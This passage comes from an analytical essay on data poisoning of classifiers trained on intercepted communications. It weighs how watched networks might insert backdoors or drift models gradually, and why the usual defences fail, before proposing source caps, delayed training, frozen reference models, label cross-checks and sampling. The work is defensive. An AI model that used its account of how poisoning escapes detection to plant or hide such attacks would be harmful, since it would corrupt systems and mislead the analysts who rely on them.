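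It's harder to say what the network would achieve. The 250 documents trained the models to produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that a similar number could make a model give a false answer to an officer's question about a particular person. The passages would also have to survive transcription from speech and any later training. If they did, the service might not detect their effect on the model. *Generative AI Models* (2024) notes that testing for such behaviour remains a significant challenge, since it may appear only at a specific time or in a particular setting.

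### Reasons to doubt that anyone would try

The first reason to doubt that these attacks would work is that a watched person gets little feedback. Spammers learn quickly whether a trick works, and they can fail a thousand times without much loss. A watched person seldom learns how the model classified him. He may not know that a model exists, what features it uses, or whether anyone has retrained it since his last message. Arrests provide some information, but very little about the model, because an arrest may result from an informant, another person's phone, or a quota. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that sometimes a division commander wants 100 arrests a month.

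The members of a network also have to understand one another, so they must coordinate every decoy phrase or change of habit, and the service may intercept the messages they send to do so. A spammer who makes a mistake loses a few emails, but the members of a network that draws attention to itself may be imprisoned or killed. Most networks can also evade the classifier more easily than they can poison its training data. They can meet in person, stop using phones or use a code word, as Hamas operatives could by calling a bomb a watermelon.

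These are good reasons to expect that small groups will rarely poison a model deliberately. They are weaker for a foreign intelligence service, which can be patient, can employ technical staff, and may learn about the model from spies or leaks. They do not apply to accidental poisoning, where an opponent's ordinary habits or evasive codes distort the model unintentionally.

The lack of known poisoning cases also shouldn't reassure a service much. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish a learning system's security, because security concerns what may happen as well as what happens on average. A service would also have trouble recognising that its own model had been poisoned, because it learns slowly, or never, whether the model's predictions were right. As Just Security explains, if a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, the model may have been wrong, or something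 may have prevented the attack. If it fails to flag someone who later does attack, it may have missed the signs, or there may have been none. Detention without trial makes this worse, since no court tests the suspicion.

A service that lacks the true labels tends to measure a model against its own earlier judgements. The NSA analysts counted how many of their model's 500 highest-scoring phones the agency had already selected for surveillance. They found 21, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The count had been five before they added the phones from intelligence reports to the training data. Some of the increase may only reflect the model learning whom the agency was already watching, and the analysts did not explain whether they had excluded the new training examples from the count. If an opponent had influenced the agency's earlier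 choices of targets, a model that reproduced those choices would still have scored well on this test.

An overall error rate would not reveal a narrow attack either. RUSI repeats +972 Magazine's claim that the Israeli army considered it tolerable for Lavender to misidentify 10% of people. Poisoning that caused one more error in every thousand cases would raise a 10% error rate to 10.1%.

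## Which defences could an intelligence service use?

Most civilian defences against poisoning need either a majority of honest senders or users who report mistakes. The owner of a spam filter usually has both, since most people who send his users mail mean no harm and the users complain when the filter loses some of it. An intelligence service that retrains on intercepts has an honest majority only in its general pool, and nobody complains about its mistakes.

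### How the civilian defences would fare

The verdicts below use the invented example, in which the watched network writes 2% of the general pool and 90% of its own.

| Defence | What it needs | General pool | Network's own pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | Trusted messages that resemble future traffic | Weak | Weak |
| Robust statistics, as in ANTIDOTE | A majority of unpoisoned data | Good for measurements such as call times | Unreliable |
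| Voting by slices | Enough slices free of poison | Good against small or short campaigns | Fails |
| Separate model for the poison | A class the opponent has not touched | Promising | Fails |
| False-positive brake | Known harmless messages | Possible if analysts read what the model flags | Too few messages |
| User reports | People who correct labels honestly | None | None |

RONI tests each training message on a small set of trusted mail, 50 messages in the Berkeley experiments. In the general pool, 50 random messages would include one relevant message on average, far too few to show whether a training message makes the model miss more of them. The service could add relevant messages from old cases, but its opponents wrote those, and next month's messages may look different. RONI did stop the dictionary attack, but a service has little reason to fear that attack.

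Robust statistics need most messages to be unpoisoned, but other people don't have to have written them. If the network poisons a tenth of its messages, 91% of its own pool is still unpoisoned and a median would still be reliable. But the service can't check how many messages are poisoned, so it can't rely on this. The general pool is much safer, although even 2% poison is not negligible by every standard. Madani and Vlajic, who designed an intrusion detector that NIST mentions, assumed that poison made up less than 2% of the training data. Medians also work better on measurements than on words.

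Voting gives no guarantee against a network whose messages appear in every slice. It would work better if the service assigned messages to sub-models by sender instead of by content. All messages from one phone would then train the same sub-model, so the phone could change only one vote, however many messages it sent. A vote of 160 to 90 would survive 34 hostile phones. But most sub-models would never train on the network's messages, so this method suits only a classifier that learns what relevant messages from many different networks have in common.

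Miller and colleagues' defence may fit the general pool best. It models the poison separately and discards supposed spam that resembles legitimate mail. A service that labels everything a network writes as relevant could use it to discard the network's chat about lifts and landlords, whether or not anyone meant that chat as poison. It would probably discard the coded messages about watermelons too, because a code works by resembling ordinary talk. The service would also have to keep the network's unread messages out of the irrelevant class, because the method relies on that class being clean.

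The false-positive brake, which stops the learning after too many false alarms, needs analysts who read what the model flags and record their verdicts. If they approve the flags without checking them, the brake has no false alarms to count. In the network's own pool, other people write 100 of the 1,000 messages. One false alarm among those 100 is a rate of 1%, twice the 0.5% limit that Kloft and Laskov used in their experiment, so the first false alarm would stop the learning.

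Spam filters can use reports from their users to correct mistakes, but an intelligence service has no equivalent. A person under surveillance will not tell the service that it has misjudged his message, and the service could not trust him if he did.

### Official guidance assumes a supplier

The most relevant official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include the owners of US national security systems. It recommends taking data from authoritative sources where possible, recording the origin of every item, and digitally signing datasets and later changes. It also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain no known poison. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls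 this approach "Know Your Supplier".

A watched network supplies the data without agreeing to, and any certificate from it would be worthless. Digital signatures still help against someone who tampers with messages after the service has collected them. For instance, they would expose the attack on stored examples that Ariffin and colleagues tested. But they would not expose a poisoned intercept, because the service receives exactly what the author sent.

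Eight countries' cyber agencies acknowledge this limit in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), which Australia drafted and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) co-signed. The guidance explains that signatures and similar checks compare data with the published source, so they miss any changes made before publication.

Data gathered automatically from the web is a closer match to intercepts, because no trusted editor checks it first. Here the NSA and its partners suggest relying on consensus. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An intelligence service can't do the same, since the facts it most wants are often known to only a few people. The agencies also advise organisations that lack the resources to check web data not to use it until better safeguards exist, but a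 service can hardly follow that advice when its purpose is to learn from its opponents' messages.

Another suggestion is to outnumber the poisoned examples, partly by making slightly altered copies of existing examples. This works only if the poisoned examples are few and the copies come from clean ones. In the network's own pool, where it wrote 900 of the 1,000 messages, making ten versions of each would produce 10,000 messages, 9,000 of them based on the network's.

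The agencies also suggest that slow change is more likely to be natural drift and abrupt change is more likely to be poisoning. This rule could mislead a service in both directions. The boiling frog attack is slow on purpose, and abrupt change can easily happen without an attack. For example, a whole network may replace its phones in a day after one arrest.

NIST is more pessimistic about attacks on selected items, which it calls "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It cites an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for poisoning aimed at a subgroup, which here might be messages from one village. It also cites work showing that, without further assumptions, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. A service would have the same trouble telling a planted phrase from one that senders use naturally.

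Officials are increasingly interested in military AI, but they have not produced a procedure for handling hostile sources. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI might affect stability between states and notes that governance proposals rarely address such attacks.

Five measures rely less on having mostly clean training data or a cooperative supplier. Some have precedents in civilian work or official advice, but none has a published test on intercepted messages, so the assessments below rest mainly on reasoning and the invented example.

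### Limiting what one source contributes

A source cap limits how much of each update may come from one person or group. Bursztein recommends such a limit for spam filters, but *AI Data Security* does not include one.

Suppose 1,000 messages reach the network's own pool each month, 900 from the network and 100 from other people. If the service caps the network's share at 20%, the other people's 100 messages must make up 80%, so the service keeps only 25 of the network's messages, chosen at random. The table uses Kloft and Laskov's formula to show the effect on an averaging detector with a window of 1,000, assuming the worst case, that every message from the network is poison.

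| | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Network's messages used each month | 900 | 25 |
| All messages used each month | 1,000 | 125 |
| Limit on expected displacement, in radii | 9 | 0.25 |
| Expected displacement after a year | 6.3 | 0.17 |

The cap makes gradual poisoning far less effective, but the service throws away 97% of the network's messages from a pool it created to study the network. It could instead keep all 900 messages and give each one 1/36 of the normal weight. That preserves rare expressions that a sample of 25 would miss, and the limit stays at 0.25. Either way, the model adapts slowly when the network really changes its habits.

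Random selection gives some protection against attacks that need a fixed number of examples. To get the nine messages that could teach SpamBayes a made-up word into a sample of 25, the network would have to put the word in about 324 of its 900 messages, which might attract attention. (Reduced weights would not have quite the same effect, since every message with the word would still reach the model.)

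A cap works only if the service knows which accounts belong together. If it allows each phone 1% of an update, a network with 35 phones can supply 35%. The service also has to limit the amount of text, because a cap that counts only messages would allow a few enormous ones, like those in the dictionary attack. In the general pool, a 20% cap would have no effect because the network writes only 2% of the messages. The cap also wouldn't stop the network from incriminating a rival, which may take a single message containing a rare surname.

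### Holding new data back

A service could hold new data for perhaps three months before training on it, rather than the single day that Kloft and Laskov suggested, and remove any messages it finds reason to distrust in that time. An informant might explain a code word, for example, or an investigation might clear someone whom the network had named.

The official version of this measure is quarantine. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend keeping outside data on isolated systems and scanning it automatically for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to internal systems. This is sensible for a purchased dataset, but an intercepted message that looks like ordinary conversation would pass the scan on the first day. Holding it longer helps only if new information arrives in the meantime.

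Delay is more useful against an opponent who sends all his poison at once. In the earlier example with 26,000 items a year, 1,300 attack items in a row moved the centre by 1.3 radii. If the operator collected three months of data and shuffled it before training, the 1,300 would be mixed with about 6,200 honest items and could move the centre by at most about 0.2 radii. Wikipedia's contents are copied for public download at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before the copy. As a related precaution, *AI Data Security* recommends copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

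A three-month delay does little to stop a patient opponent, because poison that he spreads over a year still works when it reaches the model three months later. The delay also leaves the model out of date. If the network changes its code words every two months, a model that is three months behind never learns the current ones. A long delay requires the service to store private conversations for longer, and in bulk collection most of these come from innocent people. A 30-day store like the one in the Bahamas would make a three-month delay impossible.

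### Comparing each new model with a frozen one

Before using a retrained model, the service can run it and an older model on the same messages and have analysts examine those on which the two disagree. The most worrying are messages that the older model would pass to an analyst but the new one would set aside. Messages that only the new model would pass on may reveal that it has begun to flag a particular surname or village.

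Comparing each model only with its predecessor would miss gradual poisoning. If each monthly retraining changes the verdict on 1% of messages, a comparison with last month's model always shows 1%, which looks harmless. A comparison with a year-old model could show as much as 12%, depending on how many changes cancelled out. The service therefore needs to keep at least one model that it never updates, as a baseline for comparison.

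Backdoor tests by Spelter and colleagues provide some evidence that a clean reference model helps to detect poisoning. In one test, when they examined the suspect intrusion detector alone, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st, because even clean models are sensitive to some features. When they compared the detector with the reference model, the poisoned feature ranked first. They consider the extra computing acceptable for a check at each retraining, but they tested only one dataset and one type of model.

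A service would have more trouble finding clean data for its reference model. If the network had been cultivating a false habit before the service froze the model, both models would have learned it, and comparing them would not reveal it. A frozen model also misses real changes in the target's behaviour. When the network adopts a new code word, the new model may flag it correctly while the old one does not, and this disagreement looks just like poisoning. As the frozen model ages, more of the disagreements come from real changes. Replacing it with a newer model solves that problem, but the replacement may have learned from any data poisoned since the freeze. Keeping several frozen models of different ages would help analysts see when a change began, but would give them more disagreements to read.

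### Checking labels against another channel

A service can require support from a second source before it uses a message's label for training. If a message seems to show that someone is supplying weapons, the service might look for a payment, an informant's report or a witness. The model would learn to associate the person's name with relevant messages only after such evidence confirmed the suspicion. This is the best protection against a network that names a rival to get him into trouble. It also prevents the model from learning its own earlier mistakes, because its earlier classifications would not count as confirmation.

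*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) advises the US Defense Department to combine data from different sources in ways that would greatly increase the resources an attacker needs. This works only if the sources are independent. If an opponent can mislead each of two independent sources one time in ten, he misleads both one time in a hundred. But if the second source is a report that an analyst wrote after reading the same intercepts, the opponent still misleads both one time in ten.

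Giving a model access to more sources does not in itself check one source against another. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the AI system that led US analysts to suspect a Chinese merchant ship could access both signals intelligence and open-source data. Analysts and AI systems may also rely on the same corrupted material and so make the same mistake, as Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*. In that case, agreement between a model and an experienced analyst is weaker evidence than it seems.

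Cross-checking labels does not help when a correctly labelled message contains misleading features. An informant can confirm that a message was about a weapons delivery, but not that the model should ignore its odd greeting. The larger problem is that few messages will have independent confirmation, and those that do may come from the network's less careful members. A model trained only on confirmed messages could therefore be well protected against false labels but poor at finding competent opponents.

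### Reading what the model sets aside

Analysts normally see only the messages that a model passes to them, so they never learn what it misses. To find out, the service can have analysts read and label a random sample of the messages that the model set aside. The sample must be random because a sample of only the cases the model scored as doubtful would leave out messages it misclassified with high confidence.

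The number of messages analysts must read depends on how rare the missed ones are. The table gives two invented cases. Its last column assumes that reading a message takes one minute.

| | Set aside | Relevant messages among them | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | 98,000 | 100 | About 2,900 | 48 hours |
| Network's own pool | 500 | 10 | About 130 | 2 hours |

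Sampling the network's own traffic, where gradual poisoning is most plausible, takes little enough work to do every month. In the general pool, sampling could reveal a broad failure but would almost certainly miss a narrow one. If the model misses one important message in a pool of 98,000, a sample of 2,900 has a 3% chance of including it. Nearly all of the 2,900 would also be innocent people's private messages that nobody would otherwise have read, which is a serious harm in itself.

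Analysts can also be fooled. If they read a coded message about watermelons and label it irrelevant, the sample confirms the model's error. Analysts who know the network well should make this mistake less often, but they are probably scarce.

Sampling should still come first because several of the other measures need the reliable labels it produces. Messages that analysts have read and found harmless can serve as the test set for a false-positive brake. A set-aside message that turns out to be relevant shows how to settle a disagreement with the frozen model. With sampling, the service also no longer has to assume that unread messages are irrelevant, an assumption that a hidden trigger would depend on.

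### When poison gets through

None of these measures reliably stops a patient network from attaching misleading habits to genuine messages. In a primer supported by Israel's cyber and defence research directorates, Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning. He advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan how to work when they cannot fully trust a model. He also recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when the model's answers are plausible but wrong.

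To recover from a poisoning attack, the service needs records that it started keeping long before it suspected one. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a successful attack back to the responsible training examples. If the service knows which messages trained each version of the model, it can return to an earlier version, remove everything from the suspect source and retrain. The provenance log that *AI Data Security* recommends would help by recording which account sent each intercepted message and when it entered the training data, although it cannot prove that a message was honest.

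Removing a source is easier if few parts of the system learned from it. If the service trained separate sub-models on different senders, it would have to retrain only those that used the suspect accounts. If it used a single large model, it might have to retrain from an old version and check everything the model had learned since. Meanwhile, analysts would have to rely on the older model, which would be out of date about the network, or read more of the messages themselves.
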